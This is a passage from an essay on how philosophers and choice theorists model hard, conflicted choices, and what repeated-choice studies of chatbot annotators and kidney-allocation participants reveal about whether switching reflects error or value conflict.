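Isaac Levi, in a 1986 book on decision making under unresolved conflict, argued that a choice is hard when the person has not settled how to weigh one value against another. They treat several weightings as permissible and may choose any option that comes out best on at least one of them.

A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose law scores 8 for income and 5 for fulfilment, while music scores 5 for income and 8 for fulfilment. If income has weight w and fulfilment has weight 1 − w, the totals are

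law: 5 + 3w
music: 8 − 3w.

Law is better if w is above 0.5, and music is better if w is below it. If the person considers every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 permissible, they may choose either career. If a raise increases law's income score to 8.5, its total becomes 5 + 3.5w. The new law offer is better than the old one on every permissible weighting, but it is better than music only if w is above about 0.46, so the person may still choose either career. The income score would have to rise above 12 for law to be better than music on every permissible weighting.

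Levi's approach thus produces the small-improvement pattern without a fourth relation or a vague "better than". The example assumes that each value has its own numerical scale, which Chang doubts is possible for many values. When more than one option is permissible, Levi allowed the person to use a secondary standard, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is less bad, but their choice does not mean they have resolved the conflict.

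### If the person is asked again

Philosophers developed these accounts mainly to explain which choices are reasonable, so most predict little about how often an annotator would choose A. For example, an indifferent annotator picks arbitrarily. That could produce an even split, or no variation at all if they always click the first answer and the order stays the same.

If A and B are incomparable, Raz's account permits either choice each time but doesn't predict how often a person will choose each one. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) makes a similar assumption in a formal model, where each option's utility is a range instead of a single number. If one range lies wholly above the other, the person chooses the option with the higher range. If the ranges overlap, the model doesn't determine the choice, so choosing A ten times out of ten would be as consistent with the model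 as choosing A six times and B four times.

Parity allows for more stable choices. Chang, who has also proposed that machines should recognize parity, thinks a person can respond to it by committing to one option. Someone who commits to an artistic life gives themselves a new reason to choose music, and that reason lasts unless they withdraw the commitment. A person can instead "drift" into an option without committing to it, and may then drift the other way next time. An annotator who commits to accuracy could pick A ten times out of ten even though A and B were initially on a par, so consistent answers don't show that a choice was easy.

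In his 2022 chapter, Broome adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France into a repeated choice between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French forces in Britain. On the first day, the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain. On the second, only a more dangerous one is available, and he takes it. If it is definitely true that neither option was better on either day, both choices were permissible, yet he has ended up with something worse than he could have had. Broome argues that if "better" is vague, at least one choice was wrong, because however we make the word precise, either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous passage. But there may be no fact about which choice was wrong.

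The same reasoning applies to an annotator who picks A one day and B the next. The annotator chose the worse answer on one of those days under any precise meaning of "better" that does not make A and B exactly equal. The vagueness account is therefore closer to the error reading than the other accounts of value conflict are, although it may still be impossible to tell which choice was the error. Broome adds that choosing an option becomes more permissible as the option improves within the vague zone. This suggests that people should lean more toward law as its salary rises, but it does not determine how often they will choose it.

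On Levi's account, the annotator may use a different permissible weighting each time. This predicts how often they choose each option only if we also assume how often they use each weighting. In the career example, if every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 were equally likely on each occasion, the person would choose law half the time before the raise and about 60 percent of the time after it. But Levi assigns no probabilities to the permissible weightings. If the person always used the same one, or a secondary standard always favored the same career, their choice would never vary.

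An annotator who is merely unsure, but 60 percent confident that A is better, might still pick A every time because it is their best guess. They would pick A 60 percent of the time only if their guesses varied in proportion to their confidence. More information should also make an unsure annotator's answers more consistent, while someone with a value conflict could know everything relevant about A and B and still choose either one.

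### Peterson's probabilities

Peterson defines indecision in terms of choice probability, in a theory he first published in English in 2006. A person prefers x to y to degree p if they assign probability p to choosing x over y. They are fully decided if p is 0 or 1, and more undecided the closer p is to one half. In principle, their bets reveal p. If someone would pay at most 10 kronor for a bet that pays 30 kronor if they choose Fanta, the probability they assign to choosing Fanta is one third.

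Levi and Wolfgang Spohn independently objected to assigning probabilities to one's own choices. Spohn argued that a person who bets that they will choose Fanta gains a new reason to choose it. Peterson replies that the stakes can be small enough not to change the choice, except when the two options have exactly the same expected value.

He also gives an undecided person a single value for each option by treating them as two people with different tastes and taking a weighted average. Suppose the person has a 0.7 probability of choosing Fanta over Coca-Cola. The side of them that prefers Fanta values it at 10 and Coca-Cola at 6, while the other side values Fanta at 5 and Coca-Cola at 7. The weighted averages are 8.5 for Fanta and 6.3 for Coca-Cola. These values come from both sets of tastes and the choice probability, whereas a Bradley–Terry model's scores would come from the choices alone.

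Peterson uses small improvements to distinguish indifference from indecision. An indifferent person chooses x over y with probability one half, but always chooses x once it is slightly improved. An undecided person may also choose x with probability one half, but the improvement does not settle their choice. If two options are fully incomparable, he gives no single probability, because every number from 0 to 1 is an equally good estimate of how likely the person is to choose x.

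Peterson uses Luce's choice axiom to connect choices between different pairs. Luce proposed the axiom as an empirical hypothesis, but Peterson adopts it as a standard of rationality. Under the axiom, if a person's odds of choosing x over y are 2 to 1 and of choosing y over z are 3 to 1, their odds of choosing x over z must be 6 to 1.

Luce's axiom conflicts with Peterson's test for indecision. Suppose a person chooses law with a raise over law without it 99 times in 100, and splits evenly between law without the raise and music. Under the axiom, the odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 1 multiply, so the person must choose law with the raise over music 99 times in 100. The raise would almost settle the choice, which is what Peterson expects of someone who was indifferent. To stay torn between music and the better-paid law career, the person would have to violate the axiom or turn down a raise for the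 same job nearly half the time.

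## Can a random utility model represent value conflict?

Peterson's test for indecision conflicts with Luce's choice axiom, and so with the Bradley–Terry formula. Bradley–Terry is one of many random utility models, in which each option's value is drawn afresh on each occasion. It can't describe someone who stays torn between two options after a small improvement to one of them, but other random utility models can. Those models also fit the choices of people who are just making mistakes, so a good fit doesn't show that a person's values conflict.

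### A bicycle, a pony and a trip to Rome

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, traces the standard example through three versions. In 1958, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described a consumer who finds two bundles of goods hard to compare. In 1965, Luce and Suppes gave a version, credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The store owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small extras such as a bell, and the child still hesitates. But when a parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell. In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky changed the options to a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, and a trip to Rome.

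This is the small-improvement argument in terms of choices, and we can add probabilities to it. Suppose a person picks Paris over Rome half the time, and picks Paris plus a dollar over plain Paris 99 times in 100. As in the example of law and music, Bradley–Terry then implies that the person will pick Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99 times in 100, because Paris and Rome have equal scores and the dollar adds ln(99) ≈ 4.595 to the score of Paris. If all three trips are available, Luce's rule predicts that the person will choose Rome only once in 101 times, although they choose it half the time when the only alternative is plain Paris.

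### One number per option

A different curve in place of the logistic one would not help. The problem comes from a more general assumption called simple scalability: each option has one number, and the choice probability depends only on the two options' numbers. In symbols,

P(x over y) = F(u(x), u(y)),

where F rises with the first number and falls with the second.

The person picks Paris over Rome half the time, so F(u(Paris), u(Rome)) = 0.5. They would also split evenly between Paris and an identical trip to Paris, so F(u(Paris), u(Paris)) = 0.5. Since F always falls when its second number rises, the two probabilities can be equal only if u(Rome) = u(Paris). Rome can therefore replace Paris in any comparison without changing the probability. If the person chooses Paris plus a dollar over Paris 99 percent of the time, they must also choose it over Rome 99 percent of the time.

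This argument works for any F, so Thurstone's Case V has the same problem, as does a Bradley–Terry model with a different temperature or with the 10 percent allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used.

Tversky and Russo proved in 1969 that simple scalability is equivalent to a condition on observable choices called strong stochastic transitivity. If a person picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, they must pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two figures. He and Natenzon collect several experiments that violate it:

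- Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates picked each half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time against the other.
- Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) offered lotteries to 21 students. They adjusted a risky lottery and a safe one until each student was about equally likely to pick either. A third lottery, clearly better than the safe one, won 95 percent of the time against the safe lottery but 78 percent of the time against the risky one.
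- Lea and Ryan (2015) played recorded mating calls to female túngara frogs. The frogs chose call B over A in 63 percent of trials and A over C in 84 percent, but B over C in only 69 percent.

These percentages combine many people's choices, and a group can produce Savage's pattern even if nobody in it is torn. If half of a group always prefers Paris, the other half always prefers Rome, and everyone takes a free dollar, then everyone will choose Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, but the group will still split evenly between Rome and Paris, with or without the dollar. The lottery experiment is less open to this explanation because the researchers adjusted the lotteries for each student.

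### Letting similar options vary together

A random utility model can reproduce Savage's pattern by drawing a whole ranking on each occasion. Suppose the person's ranking is

- Paris plus a dollar, Paris, Rome on 50 percent of occasions
- Paris plus a dollar, Rome, Paris on 2 percent
- Rome, Paris plus a dollar, Paris on 48 percent.

The person then chooses Paris over Rome half the time, Paris plus a dollar over Rome 52 percent of the time, and Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone every time. The dollar changes the choice only on the 2 percent of occasions when the person values Rome above Paris by less than a dollar.

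Thurstone's general law does the same with bell curves, because the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions can vary from pair to pair. Suppose the dollar raises the value of the Paris trip by 0.1. If the standard deviation for the two Paris trips is 0.04, the gain is 2.5 standard deviations, and the person picks the improved trip about 99 percent of the time. If the standard deviation for Paris and Rome is 2, the same gain is only 0.05 standard deviations, and the person picks Paris plus a dollar over Rome about 52 percent of the time.

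The two spreads can differ even if every trip has the same dispersion. If each trip has a dispersion of 1.414 and Paris and Rome are uncorrelated, the spread between them is 2. A spread of 0.04 between the two Paris trips requires a correlation of 0.9996. A correlation this high makes sense because anything that makes Paris more appealing on a given day makes both Paris trips more appealing. Case V can't reproduce Savage's pattern because it gives every pair the same spread.

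### Random weights

Thurstone's law allows the spreads to differ but doesn't explain where they come from. One explanation is that the person's weights on different values change from one occasion to the next.

Take the annotator who picks the blunt answer A over the kind answer B six times in ten. Suppose they value an answer at w times its accuracy plus (1 − w) times its kindness, and that w varies between occasions on a bell curve with an average of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If A is 3 points more accurate than B and 3 points less kind, A's advantage is

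3w − 3(1 − w) = 6w − 3.

This has an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the annotator picks A about 60 percent of the time.

If we add a useful criticism to A that raises its accuracy by 0.1, the improved version's advantage over the original is 0.1w. This has an average of 0.0525 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the annotator will practically always pick the improved version. Its advantage over B is 6.1w − 3, which has an average of 0.2025 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the annotator picks it over B about 63 percent of the time. If they picked the improved version over the original 99 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry would predict that they pick it over B more than 99 percent of the time.

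The weights affect a comparison only where the options differ. If w rises by 0.1, A gains 0.6 points relative to B, but the improved version of A gains only 0.01 points relative to the original.

The same calculation works for any number of attributes. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, describe a version from 1978 by the economists Jerry Hausman and David Wise, in which the weights follow a joint bell curve. The choice probability is then

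P(x over y) = Φ(average advantage of x / standard deviation of that advantage),

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to the given number. This is Thurstone's general law, with the spread calculated from the differences between the options and the variation in the weights.

### Elimination by aspects

In 1972, Tversky proposed a different process, called elimination by aspects, in which a person rules out options one feature at a time instead of adding up weighted values. Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, illustrates it with buying a car. The buyer first thinks of one feature, such as an automatic transmission, and eliminates every car without it. They then think of another, such as a price below $4,000, and continue until one car is left. The more important a feature is to the buyer, the more likely they are to think of it at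 each step.

Features that both options share can't eliminate either one. With two options, the probability of choosing x is therefore

(weight of what only x has) / (weight of what only x has + weight of what only y has).

Suppose the attractions of Paris that Rome lacks have a total weight of 10, as do the attractions of Rome that Paris lacks, and the extra dollar has a weight of 0.1. The dollar is the only difference between the two Paris trips, so the person always takes it. The person chooses Paris plus a dollar over Rome with probability 10.1 / 20.1, or 50.2 percent. When all three trips are available, the person goes to Rome 49.8 percent of the time and never takes the Paris trip without the dollar. Under Luce's rule, Rome's share fell to 1 percent. The person now turns down the free dollar 0 percent of the time, instead of 1 percent as in the original numbers, so the model would have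 to account for occasional slips separately.

This process is close to what people might mean by having no settled trade-off. Tversky argued that it appeals to people because it is easy to apply and justify, and doesn't require them to calculate how much of one value is worth how much of another. He also proved that a random utility model can produce the same choice probabilities. A person who never compares total values can therefore appear to choose like someone whose total values fluctuate.

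It is less clear whether people think of the deciding feature at random. In one of Slovic's experiments, 101 students filled in a missing number to make two options equally good, such as how many home runs would make one baseball player as valuable as another with a higher batting average. Later in the session, they chose between the two options. If choice depends only on each option's value, these choices should be coin tosses. But in 78 percent of cases, the students picked the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important, and 80 percent gave the same answer a week later.

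Slovic recognized that the students may have given the more important dimension too little weight when filling in the numbers. He tried another method with 14 smokers, who drew curves through combinations of cigarettes and money that they valued equally. Of the nine whose curves were usable, five still systematically chose the combination with more money, and only two showed no consistent preference. So an annotator who finds A and B equally good overall might settle the conflict with a rule such as "when in doubt, prefer accuracy" and pick A every time. A Bradley–Terry model would then treat A as far better than B.

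### Moderate utility

Thurstone's general law and elimination by aspects both divide a difference in value by a measure of how different the options are. He and Natenzon study the general form of this idea, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976. In a moderate utility model,

P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)),

where F is an increasing function and d(x, y) is a distance between the two options. In Thurstone's law, the distance is the spread. In elimination by aspects, it is the total weight of the features that only one of the two options has.

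Another example is the nested logit model, which changes Bradley–Terry only slightly. It puts similar options into groups, called nests, and divides the score difference between two options in the same nest by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose both Paris trips are in one nest, where this number is 0.02, and the dollar adds 0.092 to the score. The log odds of choosing the Paris trip with the dollar over the one without it are 0.092 / 0.02 = 4.6, which gives a probability of 99 percent. Rome is outside the nest, so the score difference isn't divided. The log odds of choosing Paris with the dollar over Rome are therefore 0.092, which gives a probability of 52 percent.

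The distance has to obey the triangle inequality: going from x to z directly can't be longer than going through y. This limits which choices the model can fit. Suppose x is better than y by a, and y is better than z by b. Then x is better than z by a + b, and the distance between x and z is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z). The ratio for x and z is therefore at least

(a + b) / (d(x, y) + d(y, z)),

which can't be smaller than both a / d(x, y) and b / d(y, z). So the person must pick x over z at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities.

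He and Natenzon proved that a set of choice probabilities fits some moderate utility model if and only if it satisfies a slightly stricter version of this condition, called moderate transitivity. Savage's example satisfies it as long as the person picks Paris plus a dollar over Rome more than half the time. The choices in the rectangle, lottery and frog experiments also satisfy it.

Moderate transitivity still rules out a lot. A weaker condition requires only that if a person chooses x over y more often than not, and y over z more often than not, then they choose x over z more often than not. The pairs of options can be ordered by how lopsided the choices between them are. With five options, moderate transitivity permits fewer than one in 17 of the orders that the weaker condition permits.

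Some random utility models violate even the weaker condition. If an annotator ranks three answers in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest, they will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. We therefore learn little from finding that some random utility model fits a person's choices, because the family includes models that produce cycles.

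### Can choices separate indifference from indecision?

Ok and Tserenjigmid approach the problem from the other direction. They start with choice probabilities and ask whether a fixed preference could explain them.

A person's choices are "induced by indifference" if there is a complete ranking, possibly with ties, such that the person sometimes chooses each top-ranked option and never any other. Their choices are "induced by lack of strict preference" if there is a ranking, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, such that the person sometimes chooses each option that no other available option beats and never chooses a beaten one. To distinguish ties from unranked pairs, Ok and Tserenjigmid count two options as tied only if they compare in the same way with every other option.

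Their three-option example has the same structure as Savage's. A person picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. When all three are available, they pick x half the time and y half the time. Let x be Rome, y Paris plus a dollar, and z plain Paris. A ranking with gaps can explain these choices if Paris plus a dollar is better than Paris and Rome is not ranked against either. Indifference can't explain them, because Rome would have to be tied with both Paris trips even though one is better than the other.

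Ok and Tserenjigmid apply both definitions to several families of models:

| Model | Induced by indifference? | Induced by lack of strict preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule, including Bradley–Terry | Always | Always |
| Elimination by aspects | Only in special cases | Always |
| Fixed values plus random errors | Not always | Always |
| Random utility models in general | Only in special cases | Only under an extra condition |

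Luce's rule passes both tests trivially, because the definitions depend only on whether each probability is zero, and under Luce's original assumptions none is. This makes the tests very sensitive to slips. If the person picks plain Paris over Paris plus a dollar once in 100 times, and also picks it occasionally when all three trips are available, their choices pass the test for indifference. One careless choice could make someone who is firmly torn between Paris and Rome count only as possibly indifferent.

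This is why Ok and Tserenjigmid treat their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Passing the test for indecision doesn't establish indecision either, as another of their examples shows. Three options have fixed values of 1, 2 and 3, and a random error raises or lowers each value by 0.7 on each occasion. The worst option sometimes beats the middle one (1.7 against 1.3), and the middle one sometimes beats the best (2.7 against 2.3), but the worst never beats the best. These choices fail the test for indifference and pass the test for lack of strict preference. Yet the person could have a complete ranking and no conflict, with error causing every unexpected choice.

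Some people whose values conflict would also fail the test for indecision. Suppose an annotator prioritizes accuracy on some days and kindness on others, and a third answer, C, is moderately accurate and moderately kind. They rank the answers A, C, B on accuracy days and B, C, A on kindness days. Neither A nor B consistently beats C, so the test requires the annotator to choose C at least occasionally when all three answers are available. They never do, because C is never their favorite. Levi's account also forbids choosing C if these are the annotator's only permissible weightings. Passing Ok and Tserenjigmid's test is necessary only for the kind of indecision in which a person may choose anything that no single alternative consistently beats.

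### The same pattern from error

The rectangle experiment shows most clearly that these models can fit choices that involve no value conflict. In *Random Choice and Differentiation*, He and Natenzon fitted a model with random weights on each rectangle's height and width to 3,744 of Tversky and Russo's comparisons, and it fitted the data very well. For two pairs with the same difference in area, they estimated the part of the distance that makes comparison harder. It was 0.053 for the pair with matching shapes and 0.269 for the pair with different shapes.

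The inmates, however, were trying to find the larger rectangle. They were rewarded for getting it right, and each pair of unequal rectangles had a correct answer, so they were not torn between height and width as values. He and Natenzon interpret the random weights as noisy perception of height and width. For the annotator, the same mathematics could represent either changes in how much they care about accuracy and kindness or errors in estimating how good each answer is overall.

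*Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, an economics paper, applies the second interpretation to preferences. The person is uncertain what two options are worth to them and chooses using a noisy signal of which is worth more. The signal is more precise when the options are easier to compare. Comparing two trips to Paris that differ only by an extra dollar involves almost no trade-offs, so the person nearly always picks the one with the dollar. Comparing Paris with Rome involves many, so they often pick the trip that is worth less to them. On this account, a person who shows Savage's pattern has a fixed value for each trip but finds it hard to work out.

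Even the randomness in elimination by aspects can be interpreted as error. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derive the model from a theory in which the consumer maximizes utility when choosing which aspect to use next, and random errors affect that choice. The result is a type of logit model, with the randomness in the choice of aspect instead of the choice of option. An annotator who usually starts with accuracy but sometimes with kindness may have no settled priority between them, or may have one and sometimes fail to follow it.

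## How often do annotators contradict themselves, and on which questions?

Random utility models can fit inconsistent choices whether they come from error or value conflict, so telling the two apart requires data in which the same person answers the same question more than once. The available evidence comes from people comparing chatbot answers, rating chatbot replies and harmful prompts, and choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney.

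### The same pair three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. It includes a small retest that is the closest match to the annotator who compares a blunt answer with a kind one. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one generated with access to their personal details and one without. The researchers selected pairs where this access made a substantial difference. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

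This share is the test–retest agreement. If a person picks A with probability p on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the expected agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

An annotator who picks A six times in ten gives the same answer twice with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, barely more than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. An agreement of 68 percent would result if the participants chose their preferred answer with probability 0.8 in every pair. It would also result if they always gave the same answer on 36 percent of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64 percent. We can't distinguish these cases with only two answers per question.

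Participants preferred the same answer again in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6 percent) when they had first called it "slightly better", and in 34 of 46 (73.9 percent) when they had called it "much better". We would expect a difference in this direction if reversals are errors, since mistakes should be rarer when the two answers are further apart in value. But with so few comparisons, a gap this large would arise about one time in six even if strength of preference made no difference.

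More surprisingly, participants changed a quarter of their strong preferences within three days. Such changes should be rare if "much better" meant a large, fixed difference in value. Weights that vary between occasions could explain them more easily. However, some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals, because moving from a preference to "about the same" also counted as a change.

People seem more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This standard is looser than the preference study's, which would count a one-point move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as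 a change. Still, both tasks require people to read two responses, so careless reading should have affected both.

### Different scores for the same text

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the answers used in RLHF do not express preferences. They searched two public datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026), for people who had given very different scores to similar items. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100 (*PRISM-X*, 2026). In PluriHarms, 100 annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

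Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of similar items inconsistent if one person's scores for them were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

Both counts include differences that are not contradictions. The researchers matched the PRISM pairs by prompt similarity, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the others, the person may have liked one reply more. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm rating, for example because it asked for more personal details about schoolchildren. In 106 cases, the annotator rated that prompt more than 15 points higher. The count of 240 includes these cases, even though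 the researchers classified them as consistent.

The researchers judged that the three remaining pairs made the same request in different words. Annotators scored the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent of these cases. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two prompts about overriding a reactor's safety systems. However, the first wording averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, so annotators on average found the first more worrying, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software are a clearer example of inconsistency. Their averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22 percent of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart.

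Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted them into four classes:

| Class | What they think happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but gave a score anyway | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
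| Constructed preference | The person formed a preference on the spot from whatever seemed relevant | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but uncrystallized preference | The person had a real view that was not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

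Constructed preferences are the closest of these to value conflict. The neutral reply about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which the person noticed first. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a random utility model can correctly describe such cases, since someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. They object that the model treats non-attitudes the same way.

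But the researchers assigned the classes by their own interpretation, without asking the annotators why their scores differed. They coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging the reply conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They used these codes to choose a class, but had no fixed rule for doing so. They classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based items. This pattern follows largely from the coding, which already included a judgment that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. And since they looked only at cases with a gap of at least 15 points, the 57 percent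 does not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

The 44 cases may not show a change over time. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model at every turn, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. Some participants may therefore have scored two copies of one text moments apart. Several of the nine published examples clearly come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." Four of the nine also include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the participant never moved a slider that started in the middle.

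*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the paper that introduced the data, reports a different set of 44 cases in which a participant scored identical replies, usually because two versions of one model gave the same answer. This set includes score gaps of any size, with a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. The paper attributes these gaps to the difficulty of placing a slider in the same spot twice.

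Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

These results rest on another measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeated questions. It divides the variance of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for randomly chosen prompts. An annotator who thinks some privacy prompts are far more harmful than others can get a high inconsistency score, even if they would give the same ratings the next day. Removing any group that gives lower ratings would also reverse some verdicts, whether or not that group was less reliable. In simulated panels of five annotators, 17 prompts changed verdict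 when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 participants in the analysis, six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the patients' features to make repeats harder to recognize.

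A participant's stability on a comparison is the share of times they chose the patient they picked more often. In three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent. In the three that divided participants, it was 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 percent. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time in all six comparisons.

Pooled labels reveal little about individuals. One patient received 52.9 percent of all choices, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's answers would score the two patients only 0.116 apart. But the average participant picked the same patient 86.4 percent of the time, so most of the near-even split came from disagreement between people.

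Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version, with 404 participants who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. The patients differed on up to eight features, including life expectancy, dependents, criminal record and time on the waiting list. Again, six comparisons appeared twice per session, this time with different numbers of trade-offs:

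- In two comparisons, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other.
- In two, each patient was better on two features and the other four were equal.
- In two, each patient was better on four features.

On average, participants departed from their more common answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and they did so less on the two one-sided comparisons than on the other four. The upper end of this range is higher than it looks, because someone who tossed a coin for all six answers would depart from their more common answer only 34 percent of the time on average. That figure is below 50 percent because the measure counts departures from whichever patient the person chose more often.

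### Carelessness and changes of mind

The kidney studies are good evidence against a constant rate of careless clicks. In two of the comparisons that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, one patient was better on every feature where the two differed, and participants switched their choice only 0.4 and 0.6 percent of the time. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers at a rate that implies a wrong answer 5 percent of the time, however clear the choice. If people clicked at random equally often on every question, random clicks could explain only a small part of the 12 to 14 percent switching on the divisive comparisons. The rest could still come from errors that become more common as the options get closer in value.

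Participants also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it in under 2 percent of trials. This low rate is weaker evidence against slips than it seems, because people might confirm a mistaken click without noticing it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page presented the rejected response as their choice, and participants did not object in 91 percent of 200 such swaps. Wu did not ask them to choose again, so the experiment does not measure how often they would have switched.

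Haste doesn't explain most of the switching. For one divisive comparison, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Keswani and colleagues likewise found that slower participants were somewhat less stable. The amount of information alone doesn't explain the switching either. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the three divisive comparisons, but four of the features favored the same patient and stability was 99.0 percent.

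A gradual change in how participants use a rating scale might explain changes in PluriHarms scores, but it can't explain the switches here, because these participants chose one of two patients. Habit could still explain some of them, since a participant who always picks the left-hand patient when in doubt will seem inconsistent if the patients swap positions.

Some participants may really have changed their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less often (a correlation of −0.12). Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on their most important feature. The researchers note that this could reflect a clearer view of what matters or mental fatigue.

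But models fitted to 60 choices are imprecise. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6 percent of comparisons. For the real participants, the figure was 79.6 percent. Some of the apparent change between sessions is therefore estimation error, and inconsistent answers would add to it even if a person's average weights stayed the same. The stability score can't distinguish changing weights from inconsistent answers, because it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A participant who chose one patient throughout the first week and the other throughout the second would score 50 percent, the same as someone who alternated.

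### More trade-offs or closer values?

People switched their choices more when some features favored one patient and some favored the other, as value conflict would predict. But balanced trade-offs also tend to make the two patients closer in overall value. A patient favored by seven features will have the higher total under most weightings, but when the features split four to four, the totals may be nearly equal, and small errors could reverse the choice even if the person's weights never change.

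Both studies estimated each participant's weights with a Bradley–Terry model and used them to score the two patients in each comparison. Both found evidence that choices were less stable when the scores were closer. Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the score difference and stability on the divisive comparisons. In Keswani and colleagues' regression, stability was 4.3 percentage points lower for each point closer the scores were. They call this closeness "difficulty", but it is calculated from the choices and does not measure whether the participant felt torn.

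Error and value conflict both explain this result easily. If a person's weights vary, their preference reverses most often when the two patients are nearly tied under their average weights. Boerstler and colleagues raise indifference as a third possibility.

Keswani and colleagues also found that participants who seemed to consider more features were less stable, even after accounting for closeness. This gives some support to the value conflict explanation, since someone who looks only at life expectancy has nothing to trade off. But random answers can produce the same pattern. If a person often answers at random, no feature predicts their choices well, so a fitted model tends to spread its weight over many features.

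Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why a person's preferences changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons. All six of their repeated comparisons set some features against others, so they lack a useful control, such as a pair of patients who differ only in that one would gain 15 years of life and the other 14. That pair would be close in value without any conflict. If people nearly always chose the extra year, but kept switching between patients with opposing strengths and the same estimated difference in value, closeness in value alone could not explain the switching.

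## What do choice experiments say about why people switch?

Economists have studied switching mainly with lotteries, where they can estimate how close two options are in value and pay people for their choices. They have also tested similarly valued pairs without a trade-off, a control that the kidney studies lacked.

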